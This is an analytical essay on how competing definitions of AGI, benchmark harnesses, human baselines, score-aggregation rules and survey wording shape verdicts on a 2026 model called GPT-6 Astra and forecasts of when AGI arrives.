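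In June 2026 Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, compared approaching AGI to driving to the San Francisco Bay Area. In both cases, people argue more about where the boundary lies as they get closer. A driver leaving Chicago can head west without knowing which towns count as part of the Bay Area. Near the end, passengers may argue about whether they have arrived, even though they agree about where the car is.

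The comparison explains how a vague destination can be useful for years and then cause arguments. It also suggests that more arguments about the definition could be a sign of progress, although money and publicity can cause them too. But a car is in only one place at a time, whereas an AI system can be well past the boundary in mathematics and still far from it in remembering last week's work. People may therefore disagree about which ability to judge by, as well as where to put the boundary.

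### Disagreements about words and about AI systems

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's distinction between prescriptive and empirical criticisms helps to sort these disputes. A *prescriptive* criticism is that a system must work in a certain way to count as AGI, whatever tests it passes. An *empirical* criticism is that a method won't produce the desired abilities. A system's behavior can disprove only an empirical criticism.

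A simple way to check whether a dispute about AGI is about facts is to ban the word "AGI" and ask both sides to predict the results of a particular test. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig might well have made the same predictions about the chatbots of 2023 as Morris and colleagues, in which case they differed mainly over the word. Vannacci could accept that a language model will pass every exam and still deny that it is intelligent, so his objection concerns what intelligence is. Marcus and his co-authors disagree with Chen and colleagues partly about facts. Marcus's group expects models to become unreliable when circumstances change slightly, which researchers can test by removing a key fact from a medical case and checking whether a model notices.

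Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI's economic effects to take decades. This is a factual claim, so someone who expects most office work to disappear within five years disagrees with them even if they all define AGI the same way.

The dispute with Blili-Hamelin and colleagues is partly about values, so a better definition or forecast would not end it. Two laboratory directors could agree on what a general system would do and when it would arrive, and one might still prefer to spend the computing budget on detecting cancer.

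## GPT-6 Astra under each framework

Greg Brockman and Jensen Huang named no test that could prove them wrong when they spoke about GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Others have since compared the model with several definitions of AGI and reached different verdicts, even when they used the same evidence.

### What Brockman and Huang claimed

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI President Greg Brockman told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. He was less specific before the launch in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, where he said that the previous model, Astra or the next one would "cross most people's AGI threshold". This is a prediction about how people will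 use the term, so it could be checked with an opinion poll but not by testing Astra.

Huang was blunter, posting on X on 6 September that AGI had arrived. He credited Astra and the 100,000 Nvidia chips that OpenAI had used to train it, after deleting an earlier post that put the number at 300,000 (Fortune, 2026). The Next Web (2026) pointed out that Huang had dropped Brockman's hedge and was describing a product he did not build.

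Huang had made a similar announcement in March, when the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him how long it would be before AI could start a technology company and grow it to a value of $1 billion. "I think we've achieved AGI," Huang replied, according to an earlier article in Fortune (2026), and he added that Fridman had not said the company must stay that valuable. Few AI researchers define AGI this way, but the definition does provide a test. The March claim is also hard to reconcile with the September post, because if AGI already existed in March, Astra could not have brought it six months later.

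Gary Marcus replied that Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had offered "no evidence and no definitions", as quoted in Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*. Marcus also asked whether Huang had a financial incentive, and he plainly does. Rebecca Johnson told Information Age that OpenAI's own definitions exposed serious flaws in the claims about Astra. Mike Knoop, a co-founder of ARC Prize, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

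At the end of 2024, Marcus and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage made a bet about ten very different tasks and proposed that success on at least eight would be strong evidence of generality. In *On Progress Toward AGI*, a forum thread that reproduces his comments on Astra, Marcus said that, as far as he knew, no AI had yet succeeded on any of them.

Forrester, an advisory firm that considers Astra an AGI, accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts. It says he helped write the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues and then turned to the ten tasks, several of which look to Forrester more like tests of superintelligence. Marcus chose the tasks almost a year before that definition appeared in October 2025, so he did not invent them to exclude Astra, though they may well be too hard for a definition of AGI.

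### The evidence, framework by framework

On 10 September the AGI Society assessed Astra against tests that researchers have proposed since Turing's time. For some of these tests, including Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace Test, the only evidence came from earlier GPT models. To pass the Lovelace Test, a machine must create something that its designers cannot explain from its design.

The Society also lists Astra's benchmark results, which vary widely, from 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, to 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of professional work. OpenAI compares these scores with those of other models rather than people, so they do not show how Astra ranks among skilled adults.

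Evidence on a single ability can also conflict. OpenAI reports that Astra hallucinated on 4.2% of an internal benchmark. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, found a rate of 51% on its own knowledge benchmark, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. The two tests may define a hallucination differently, and two Stanford researchers complained that OpenAI did not give the number of questions in its benchmark. OpenAI's figure changed to 2% for a time on launch day, then went back to 4.2%. Hendrycks and colleagues use a different test, SimpleQA, so neither result can be used for the hallucination part of their score.

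Overall scores disagree as well. MindStudio, a software vendor, reports that Astra set a record on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which estimates a general factor behind performance on many benchmarks. On the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, Astra scored 61, no higher than the model it replaced and five points behind Claude Fable 5.1. The results can differ because the two indexes combine different benchmarks.

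The table extends the AGI Society's comparison to the main frameworks and adds later models where they have results.

| Framework | What it measures | Evidence on Astra | Verdict on Astra | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levels of AGI (Morris and colleagues) | Performance against skilled adults, over a wide range of tasks | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| OpenAI's charter | Autonomous systems that outperform people at most valuable work | About 21% on the Remote Labor Index; Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% | Not met on this sample of work | Finishing whole commissions to a client's standard |
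| METR's time horizon | Length of the tasks a model completes half the time | About a human work week, according to press reports | None, since METR sets no AGI threshold | Judgment, on which recent models did worse |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Ten cognitive domains, scored out of 100 | Untested; GPT-5 scored 57 | Untested | In GPT-5, long-term memory storage above all |
| Burnell and colleagues | Percentile among adults on ten faculties | Untested; many of the necessary tests do not exist | Untested | Untested |
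| Psychometrics | Factors behind many test scores | A record on one index, no gain on another | None, since neither index sets an AGI threshold | Factor analysis cannot detect an ability that every model lacks |
| ARC Prize | Learning any human skill as efficiently as people do | 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3; GPT-6.2 reached 100% and Gemini 4 Argon 97.5% | Not shown to be AGI | Open-ended problems without fixed rules and goals |
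| LeCun, Patel and others | World models, lasting learning and choice of goals | Good models of small games; otherwise untested | Untested | Prediction of the physical world, learning on the job |
| Marcus and Brundage | Success on eight of ten varied tasks | Untested at launch | Not met | Eight successes |
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig | Breadth of topics, tasks and instructions | The chatbots of 2023 already qualified | AGI, by implication | Reliability, which they do not require |
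| Blili-Hamelin and colleagues | No single quantity | Not applicable | None, since they reject AGI as a goal | A choice of specific goals |

The evidence on world models comes from the notes Astra wrote while it played ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize found that it described each game as a set of logical rules, in a shorthand it made up as it played. One note recorded the turn number and the player's coordinates, and that the player was facing west and carrying nothing. Astra can therefore build a usable model of a small world with exact rules. LeCun's doubts concern video and the physical world, where the next state is much harder to write down.

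### One model in two harnesses

Days after the launch, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model produced the proof, and Astra translated it into a form that a computer could check. The AGI Society warns that abilities spread across several systems are not necessarily abilities of Astra.

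Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 are an example of the same problem within a single product. Playing a game takes many requests to the model, and the model retains nothing between requests, so the harness has to supply any information about earlier moves.

ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface. It supplies the information needed to play and any notes the model saved. As play continues, the model loses any reasoning it did not write down.

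The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI built for its own models. It keeps Astra's reasoning between requests, in a form that ARC Prize cannot read, and condenses long conversations. In the hospital analogy, the same doctor would stay all day and forget only some details of the morning.

ARC Prize ran Astra in both harnesses at six settings for how much it reasons before it acts.

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
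|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra mostly did better with more reasoning when it had only its notes, perhaps because it had to work out again what it had lost. With the adapter, the reasoning setting hardly mattered. Even with reasoning turned off, Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter than at maximum reasoning in the Standard harness. Astra should then have had little hidden reasoning to preserve, so much of the gain probably came from keeping the conversation itself. On the games Astra solved in both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens and finished about 3.7 times as fast with the adapter.

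The Standard harness measures how models from different companies compare under equal conditions, while the adapter measures how well Astra plays with the memory features that its maker designed for it. Comparing a score from one with a score from the other is misleading. News outlets, including The Next Web, compared Astra's adapter score of 99.9% with the 7.8% that its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored on the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness, which is still a large improvement over Sol.

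ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the Standard harness. If so, Astra fell well short even on this one benchmark. But the people who set the human baseline could remember their thoughts between moves without a scratch pad, while Astra in the Standard harness lost its thoughts after every move and had only a scratch pad. The adapter therefore seems fairer for comparing Astra with people.

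The Next Web argues that the 99.9% score belongs to an assembled system, while OpenAI sells a model. This distinction is weaker than it sounds, because the adapter relies on documented features that any developer can use. The article's title also gives the harness too much credit. A good harness can reveal that a model is able to work out the rules of a game, but it cannot work them out itself. With a harness built by Nvidia, Claude Opus 5 went from 30.2% to clearing every level.

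The boundary is harder to draw when the model makes its own tools, because people usually get credit for tools they make themselves. Astra made its own tools in the harness that let it run code. In a maze game with guards, it first wrote a program to find its way, then others for combat and for predicting the guards' patrols.

### Whether Astra's notes count as memory

Burnell and colleagues defend testing the whole system by pointing out that the human brain also consists of connected modules with different functions. They would therefore test memory only by asking how much a system remembers, how accurately and for how long, since terms such as "long-term memory" describe brain mechanisms that an AI system may not share.

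Hendrycks and colleagues regard long context windows and document search as workarounds that hide the lack of a real memory. Long contexts take a lot of computation and can overload a model's attention. Document search only retrieves facts from a database, whereas a real memory would grow with experience.

A feature that OpenAI launched with Astra tests the two views. In Codex, the company's coding tool, earlier models summarised their work whenever the context window filled up, and each summary could lose details, such as why an attempted repair had failed. Astra can instead keep notes across context windows and search earlier windows for anything the notes left out. OpenAI introduced this as an experimental option and planned to make it the default for Astra within weeks.

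Suppose a programmer mentions on Monday that a client's database rejects any date before 1970. By Thursday Astra has filled several context windows, but it finds the remark and writes its code accordingly. Burnell and colleagues could say that the system remembered the fact for three days. Hendrycks and colleagues could reply that Astra's parameters have not changed since Monday, and that Codex stored the fact.

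They suggest that a real long-term memory might be a module that keeps adjusting the model's parameters in response to experience. Such a module would also be an added part, so their objection cannot be to added parts as such. A more important difference is that changed parameters can affect everything a model does, while a note helps only if the model reads it at the right moment. If Astra does not detect a problem with dates, it may never search for a note about them.

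The Oxford comma item from Hendrycks and colleagues tests this difference, because the system has to apply the user's preference without a reminder. If Astra did so in a new project a week later, the user would hardly care where the preference had been stored. If it used the comma only after someone told it to check its notes, that would show that it could look up the preference, not that it remembered it.

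The published results do not settle how Astra would do. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 96.3% on a test of finding particular items in texts of roughly 500,000 to a million tokens, compared with 73.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. However, Artificial Analysis found that Astra was worse than Sol at reasoning over long texts. Finding a remark and seeing why it matters are evidently separate skills, and neither test involved a delay of several days.

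On present evidence, Astra has a form of long-term memory when it works in Codex, but Codex supplies much of it, and nothing suggests that the model's parameters change with use. Testing Astra and Codex together would still not guarantee a pass under the DeepMind framework, because Burnell and colleagues treat learning as separate from memory and include in it improving at a skill through practice. Notes can preserve the steps of a procedure without necessarily making the system better at carrying them out, just as a person can read the steps for parallel parking and still not be good at it.

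### One claim and five families of definition

Aguilera Briones had already used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to show how much a verdict can depend on the definition. The paper's method, DAF-AGI, checks a single claim against five families of definition. The claim was that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Aguilera Briones composed it from arguments common at the time rather than quoting a particular person.

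- *Performance* definitions, which ask only for better results than people on a set of tasks, could certify the claim if the tasks were broad enough.
- *Economic* definitions gave no answer without evidence that AI was replacing labour across the economy.
- *Levels of AGI* placed the systems at Emerging, below the level that Aguilera Briones takes to match most earlier ideas of AGI.
- *Psychometric* definitions did not certify it, because GPT-5 had serious gaps, especially in memory.
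- *Skill-acquisition* definitions did not certify it either, because the best entry in the 2025 ARC contest solved only 24% of the puzzles.

The claim sounds stronger than it is because it mentions a well-educated adult. Hendrycks and colleagues also use a well-educated adult as their standard, but they require a system to match that adult in all ten domains, while the claim requires success only on "many" tasks. A reader could accept evidence that a system meets the weaker requirement and mistakenly conclude that it meets the stronger one.

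Aguilera Briones also graded each definition on whether it could settle a public dispute about AGI. The five criteria were whether the definition can be turned into a test, whether it requires breadth, whether it is clear about autonomy, whom or what it compares systems with, and whether its threshold stays fixed. The performance definition, the only one that could certify AGI, did worst overall, with a middling grade on the first criterion and low grades on the other four.

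This result needs some caution because Aguilera Briones chose the definitions, composed the claim and did all the scoring alone, and acknowledges that independent scorers still need to try the method. The performance definition was also the paper's own reconstruction of a popular view, not one that a particular researcher had published. That definition requires little beyond outperforming people, so it is unsurprising that a claim about outperforming people met it.

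Some of the evidence is also out of date. Astra scored 95.0% on ARC-AGI-2, the benchmark behind the 24% figure, so a low score there is no longer a reason to withhold the AGI label. ARC Prize still withholds it, but now on the grounds that its games are too narrow to prove generality. The economic family also has more evidence to draw on, and the Remote Labor Index currently counts against the claim that Astra is AGI. The psychometric family and Levels of AGI would each need a new rating of Astra.

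### Where the verdicts part

Many of the verdicts on Astra differ because the frameworks measure different quantities. Astra can learn an unfamiliar game in about half as many moves as the median player and still fail nearly four out of five freelance projects. Both results can be correct, and more tests of either kind would not reconcile them. Similarly, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig can call a model general because of the range of things it attempts, while ARC Prize requires the ability to learn any skill that a person can.

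Other differences come from *where testers draw the boundary of the system*. That choice accounts for the gap between 62.7% and 99.9%, and for much of the dispute over Astra's notes. It can also change which model scores higher. GPT-6.2 beats Claude Fable 5.2 on ARC Prize's main list, but loses to it by about 11 points when each model has only its own notes. People who disagree about the boundary can still agree on the facts if every score comes with a description of the harness.

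Under other frameworks, the obstacle is missing test results. Astra has no rating on Levels of AGI, no score out of 100 from Hendrycks and colleagues, and no DeepMind profile of ten faculties, so nobody can say whether these frameworks would agree about it. The DeepMind profile will take the most work. A grader could start on the memory items from Hendrycks and colleagues today and have results in about a week.

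## How the human baseline and the scoring rule change the verdict

Two people who accepted a full set of results for Astra could still disagree about whether it has reached human level, because they might compare it with different humans or combine its strengths and weaknesses into one verdict in different ways.

### One score, five comparison groups

Suppose a system scores 70 out of 100 on a test of statistical reasoning, in which it must judge whether the figures in a report support its conclusions. The table gives invented results for five groups of people. The standard deviation measures how widely a group's scores spread around its average, and the percentiles assume that each group's scores follow a bell curve.

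| Comparison group | Average score | Standard deviation | The system's percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| General public | 50 | 15 | 91st |
| Adults with at least an upper secondary education | 55 | 14 | 86th |
| Well-educated adults | 64 | 12 | 69th |
| Adults who have studied statistics | 70 | 10 | 50th |
| Working statisticians | 82 | 8 | 7th |

Morris and colleagues compare a system only with adults who have the relevant skill, so they would rate this performance as Competent. Someone who applied their percentile bands to the general public would rate it as Expert, and someone who applied them to working statisticians would rate it below Competent.

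Comparing a system only with skilled adults stops it from getting a high rating too easily. A program that writes poor Finnish still writes it better than most people, because most people can't write Finnish at all. But with this baseline, the rating depends on who counts as skilled. People who once passed a statistics course would set quite a different standard from people who use statistics every week.

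Hendrycks and colleagues base their "well-educated adult" on a description of a person, not a sample of people. They explain that a score of 100% represents someone "highly proficient" who has mastered every area they test. This standard is stricter than it sounds, because many graduates have forgotten their calculus and can't judge a rhythm.

Baselines based on the general public can also be stricter than they sound. For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize uses the median of the players who completed a level. If only four out of ten players complete it, that median falls between the second-best and third-best of the ten. On ARC-AGI-2, typical people average 60%, but every task was solved by at least two people, according to a 2025 forum post, *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*. GPT-6.2's 95.8% is far above the average person's score but slightly below the 100% that people have achieved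 collectively.

Professional baselines vary just as much. *TasteVal* (2026) tests how well AI systems choose and interpret experiments, and compares them with 24 researchers who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Each researcher was paid to read about the field for 4 to 16 hours before starting. The researchers had the same time limit, computing budget and AI coder as the AI systems, but could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two researchers attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline.

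Comparing a system with the best human attempt makes the baseline harder to beat. If a system were exactly as good as the researchers it was compared with, and everyone's results varied by chance in the same way, it would beat the better of two researchers only a third of the time and the best of five only a sixth of the time. A report that a system fell short of "the expert baseline" therefore means little unless it gives the number of experts.

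*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI systems' chemical and biological abilities, asks developers to publish that number, along with the participants' qualifications and how the developer recruited them. For experts, it also asks for their field and their education or professional experience. The field matters because neither a virologist nor a chemical engineer is a good baseline for the other's work.

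### Choosing the right humans

*If your AGI definition excludes most humans, it sucks*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues for comparing AI with ordinary people. A system that could do anything any human can do on a computer would need Einstein's abilities as well as everyone else's. Almost nobody meets that standard, although people are the usual examples of general intelligence. One commenter disagreed, arguing that people with uncommon abilities do everything interesting that humanity does, and that older warnings about AGI concerned systems with such abilities.

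An ordinary person is the better comparison for deciding whether a system is generally intelligent at all, but physicists are the better comparison for judging whether AI will transform physics.

Another commenter proposed using the median human after a month of training as the baseline. This deals with skills most people have never learned, such as chess, where an untrained median person may not know the rules. It is also close to ARC Prize's idea of AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can. The drawback is that testers would have to train a large group of people for a month in every skill on the list.

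Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, would compare AI with the whole world's population. They complain that many existing baselines come from students, crowd workers or whoever was easy to recruit, often in rich Western countries. Their scale measures a question's difficulty by how few people could answer it:

level = −log_B(share of people who succeed)

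With a base *B* of 10, a question that one person in ten can answer is at level 1, and a question that one in a thousand can answer is at level 3.

Nobody has tested a sample of the whole world on these questions. Romero and colleagues gave language models the results of one group and asked them to estimate how a larger population would do. They checked the method on tests where they knew both groups' results. On a set of reasoning puzzles, the estimates were off by 3 to 4 percentage points on average. On an international test of schoolchildren's mathematics and science, they were off by 12 to 16 points. The estimates for that test correlated with the true results at about 0.5 to 0.7, while the smaller groups' unadjusted results correlated at about 0.83, so the adjustment seems to have made the ranking of questions worse. Estimates for the whole world deserve even less confidence because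 they extend further beyond the available data.

The study does show that the same numbered level can be much rarer among people on one scale than on another. When Romero and colleagues checked the 18 ability scales of Zhou and colleagues against their own estimates, each step up the knowledge scale cut the share of people who would succeed by a factor of about 5, while each step up the attention scale cut it by a factor of about 17. Three steps would therefore cut it by a factor of about 130 for knowledge and 4,900 for attention. A system at level 4 on both scales would be much more unusual, by human standards, in its attention than in its knowledge.

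Some questions have no single human answer. If 60% of people would accept a late apology, a test that marks the majority answer as correct gives full marks to a model that always accepts. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) recommends comparing the spread of a model's answers with the spread of people's when the model is meant to represent a population. Comparing spreads matters most for tests of social cognition, where a percentile may rank people by how conventional they are.

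### Four ways to combine ten scores

GPT-5's ten domain scores, which Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2025, are old enough to be a historical example. As fractions of full marks, they are

0.9, 1, 1, 0.7, 0.4, 0, 0.4, 0.4, 0.6, 0.3

The zero is for long-term memory storage. The table applies four rules to these scores and to those of a hypothetical GPT-5 that differs only in scoring 0.9 on memory.

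| Rule | GPT-5 | GPT-5 with better memory |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 57% | 66% |
| Median | 50% | 65% |
| Geometric mean | 0% | 60% |
| Minimum | 0% | 30% |

The geometric mean is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, so a single zero makes the total zero. If GPT-5 had scored 1% for memory, its geometric mean would have been about 39%, and if it had scored 0.1%, about 31%. Few tests can distinguish such low scores. A system with a 1% chance of passing each of 50 independent memory questions would fail all of them about 60% of the time.

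If the total is the mean of the domain scores, improving memory by 0.9 adds nine points, as would the same improvement in any other domain. If the total is the lowest domain score, improving memory raises it to 30%, because speed is then the lowest score.

The choice of rule affects the verdict less than these figures suggest. Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as a score of 100%. A mean, geometric mean or minimum can reach 100% only if every domain does, though a median could reach it with four domains at zero. The rule does affect how close a system appears to be to AGI, which matters to anyone who treats 90% as near enough. A system that scored 100% in nine domains and zero in memory would have a mean of 90% and a minimum of zero. Hendrycks and colleagues give a similar example, and recommend publishing the ten domain scores along with the total because the total could mislead.

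### The coherence-based measure

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that an average lets exceptional ability in some domains hide complete failure in others. The proposed alternative uses the *generalised mean*, a formula that includes the other means as special cases:

M_p = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s_n^p) / n)^(1/p)

Here *s₁* to *s_n* are the domain scores, and the exponent *p* sets how much a strong domain can make up for a weak one. When *p* is 1, the formula gives the ordinary mean. As *p* approaches 0, it approaches the geometric mean. When *p* is −1, it gives the harmonic mean, which is stricter, and as *p* falls without limit, it approaches the minimum. A system that scores 0.9 in one domain and 0.1 in another gets 50%, 30%, 18% and 10% under these four rules. A system that scores 0.5 in both gets 50% under all four.

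Fourati averages the results over all exponents from −1 to 1 instead of choosing one, which gives GPT-5 24% and GPT-4 7%. GPT-5's result falls from 58% at an exponent of 1 to 50% at 0.5 and 16% at 0, and it is practically zero at −0.5 and −1. The GPT-5 figures use an earlier version of its scores, but the total differs from the later one by only one point, which has little effect.

The 24% depends heavily on the value used to replace zeros. The formula breaks down if a score is exactly zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with 0.000001, which is small enough to leave the other domain scores unchanged but still affects the total. With a floor of 1% instead, GPT-5 would get about 36%.

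The tiny floor can also make the score reward a trivial improvement more than a large one. On GPT-5's current scores, raising memory from one millionth to 1%, which a user would hardly notice, would lift the geometric mean from 15% to 39%. Raising it from 1% to 90% would add only about 22 more points, even though the system would go from having almost no memory to remembering most of what it is told.

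As supporting evidence, Fourati notes that 24% is closer than 58% to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, which were about 10% or 18% depending on the version. The comparison is weak because a percentage of puzzles and a percentage of human abilities are on different scales, and the numbers would not have been as close with a different floor. The evidence would be stronger if the measure ranked many systems in the order of their success at other work.

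Strict rules are also sensitive to how finely a list divides abilities, because a longer list gives the same system more chances to score zero. When Fourati applies a geometric mean within each domain, GPT-5's reasoning score drops from 70% to 19% because it failed the card-sorting task, worth one point out of ten. Its hearing score drops from 60% to nearly zero. If each domain's score were its lowest component, GPT-5 would get zero in seven of the ten domains.

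### Worst-case rules and profiles

*The Geometry of Benchmarks* (Chojecki, 2025) proposes a worst-case rule at two stages. A system's score for each family of abilities, such as reasoning, memory or social interaction, is its lowest result on any test battery for that family. To reach a given level, the system must pass the threshold in every family and still pass after small changes to the tests. A developer could not reach a higher level by improving mathematics while neglecting memory.

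The weakness of this approach is that measurement errors accumulate. Suppose a system's true ability is five points above the threshold in all ten families, and the typical random error on each result is also five points. It would have an 84% chance of passing in any one family, but only an 18% chance of passing in all ten. More precise tests would help, and so would a rule that accounts for the error.

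Burnell and colleagues propose reporting a system's score on each faculty without combining the scores into a total. They consider requiring a system to match the best person in the sample on every faculty, but use the 99th percentile instead because the uncertainty of a maximum is hard to estimate.

A profile of separate ability scores preserves information that a total score discards, but it is often not enough to rank two systems. If one is better at memory and the other at reasoning, a buyer has to decide which ability matters more. A law firm that knows its own work can reasonably make that choice, but the choice doesn't establish which system is closer to AGI in general.

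### Can one ability make up for another?

Each formula assumes something about the tasks a system will face. Imagine a system that has a 95% chance of reading a contract correctly, a 95% chance of calculating the payment, and a 20% chance of remembering a change that the client mentioned last week. If the job needs all three, and failures are independent, the chance of success is

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.2 ≈ 18%

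If another task offered three separate routes to the answer, with the same three chances of success, the system would fail only if all three routes failed:

1 − 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.8 ≈ 99.8%

The average of the three chances is 70%, which is badly wrong for both tasks. So whether strengths can compensate for weaknesses depends on the task as well as the system.

People often work around their limitations, as when someone with a poor memory keeps a diary or a deaf lawyer reads a transcript. *A bad definition of AGI*, another LessWrong post, uses a similar idea against Hendrycks and colleagues, who discount workarounds such as long context windows partly because they are inefficient and take a lot of computation. The post replies that training any language model also takes a lot of computation, so this can't separate a workaround from a real ability. It adds that people might live for a hundred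 years with systems that are obviously AGIs but fail their definition. The argument is strong where a workaround is reliable, but a diary doesn't help someone who forgets to open it.

Hendrycks and colleagues average the scores, which fits poorly with their comparison of a mind to an engine whose weakest parts limit its power. Fourati cites research finding that limited working memory and slow processing hold back reasoning and learning in people. But these findings may not apply to AI. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and zero for long-term memory storage, which would be nearly impossible for a person, who has to remember mathematics to learn it. A model's weakness in one domain evidently need not lower its test scores in another, though it could still make the model fail at a long project.

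*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) argues that an uneven model can be hard to work with, even if it performs well on average, when people cannot tell which of its answers to trust. If an assistant misreads 5% of invoices at random, somebody has to check them all, but if it misreads only handwritten ones, a person can check those and trust it with the rest.

Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are some evidence for both sides. When Astra had only its own notes, extra reasoning made up for much, but not all, of the lost memory.

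To find out, researchers could give the ten domain tests to many systems, measure how often each system completes real commissions, such as those in the Remote Labor Index, and find the value of *p* that best predicts success on commissions they had set aside. A value near 1 would mean that strengths usually compensate for weaknesses, while a very negative value would mean that the weakest ability mostly determines success. The best value might differ between tasks such as translating a page and managing a building project.

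Hendrycks and colleagues have published scores for only two models, far too few for such a study. AI systems' scores on different abilities also tend to rise together, so even a large sample might contain few pairs with the same average and very different profiles. An experiment on a single model would be easier to interpret. Researchers could give the model the same commissions with and without lasting memory, at several reasoning settings. If memory helped on long commissions at every setting but made no difference on short ones, no single scoring rule would be right for both.

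## What the disagreement does to forecasts

Anyone who forecasts a date for AGI has to decide which people AI must match and whether it can fail at some tasks and still count as AGI. Since 2023, median dates from surveys and forecasting sites have ranged from 2027 to 2116, and much of that range comes from differences in how the questions are worded.

### One survey, two dates

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024; journal version 2025) reports an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues. Each respondent received one of two questions about human-level AI, assigned at random.

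- *High-level machine intelligence* exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers".
- *Full automation of labour* exists when, for every occupation, someone could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than people.

Both questions were about what would be feasible, not what businesses would adopt, and excluded work where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury.

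| Question | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 50% date in the 2022 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task | 2027 | 2047 | 2060 |
| Every occupation | 2037 | 2116 | 2164 |

Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task should also be able to do every occupation. A surgeon, for example, reads scans, operates and talks to patients. Yet the date by which the respondents gave machines a 50% chance of being able to do every occupation was 69 years later than their date for every task.

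Grace and colleagues do not know why, but they suggest several explanations. Respondents reached the question about occupations after answering questions about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and after being asked to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Picturing particular jobs may have made automation seem harder. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that no major disruption would hold up science. Some respondents may also have thought of physical work only when they read about occupations, or taken "automation" to mean that businesses were using the machines, despite being instructed otherwise.

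The forecasts also depended on how the question was asked. Half the respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of AI getting there. The other half gave the chance that AI would get there within a fixed number of years, usually 10, 20 and 50. For the same definition of high-level machine intelligence, the first group reached a 50% chance in 2040, 17 years away, and the second group in 2057, 34 years away. Nobody knows which format is more accurate, so Grace and colleagues weighted them equally. They fitted a curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves, which produced the date of 2047.

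Both headline dates are now outdated. The researchers' median date for AI being able to do every task moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022, then by 13 years over the next year. They also expected AI to need another 27 years, until about 2050, to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. An internal OpenAI model produced a proof for one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026, about three years after the forecast.

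### What newer forecasts ask

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026. The institute regularly questions a panel of AI experts and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. For this survey, it defined AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

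- it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job;
- it costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

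The 2050 date applies only if AGI arrives this century. The experts put the chance of that at about 80%, so their overall chance of AGI by 2050 is about 0.8 × 50%, or 40%. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%. The conditional chance rises from 50% in 2050 to 75% in 2065, so a straight line between those points gives a date of about 2057. This date is approximate because the calculation treats the median answers as if one person had given them all.

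The date is later than the 2047 given by the 2023 survey, although the new definition leaves out physical work. The two surveys had different respondents and conditions, so the later date does not show that experts have become more pessimistic. The institute's article also describes the target in two ways, as beating the 90th percentile and, in a footnote, as beating "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical tasks. The footnote's target is harder.

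Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, gives much earlier dates. It has one question about the first "weakly general" AI system and another about the first "general" one. Each requires a single unified system to pass four tests. Manifold's market *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies the second question and gives its rules in full.

| | Weaker question | Stronger question |
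|---|---|---|
| Conversation | A Turing test of the kind used for the Loebner Prize's silver medal | A two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges try to expose the machine |
| Knowledge and language | The Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests what a pronoun refers to | At least 75% in every subject of a large question set, and 90% on average |
| Mathematics or programming | A 75th-percentile score on the SAT mathematics exam, with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data | At least 90% of interview-level programming problems right at the first attempt |
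| Games or robotics | Exploring all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Putting together a detailed model car from written instructions |
| Median in late 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |
| Middle half of forecasts | September 2026 to November 2029 | March 2028 to October 2036 |

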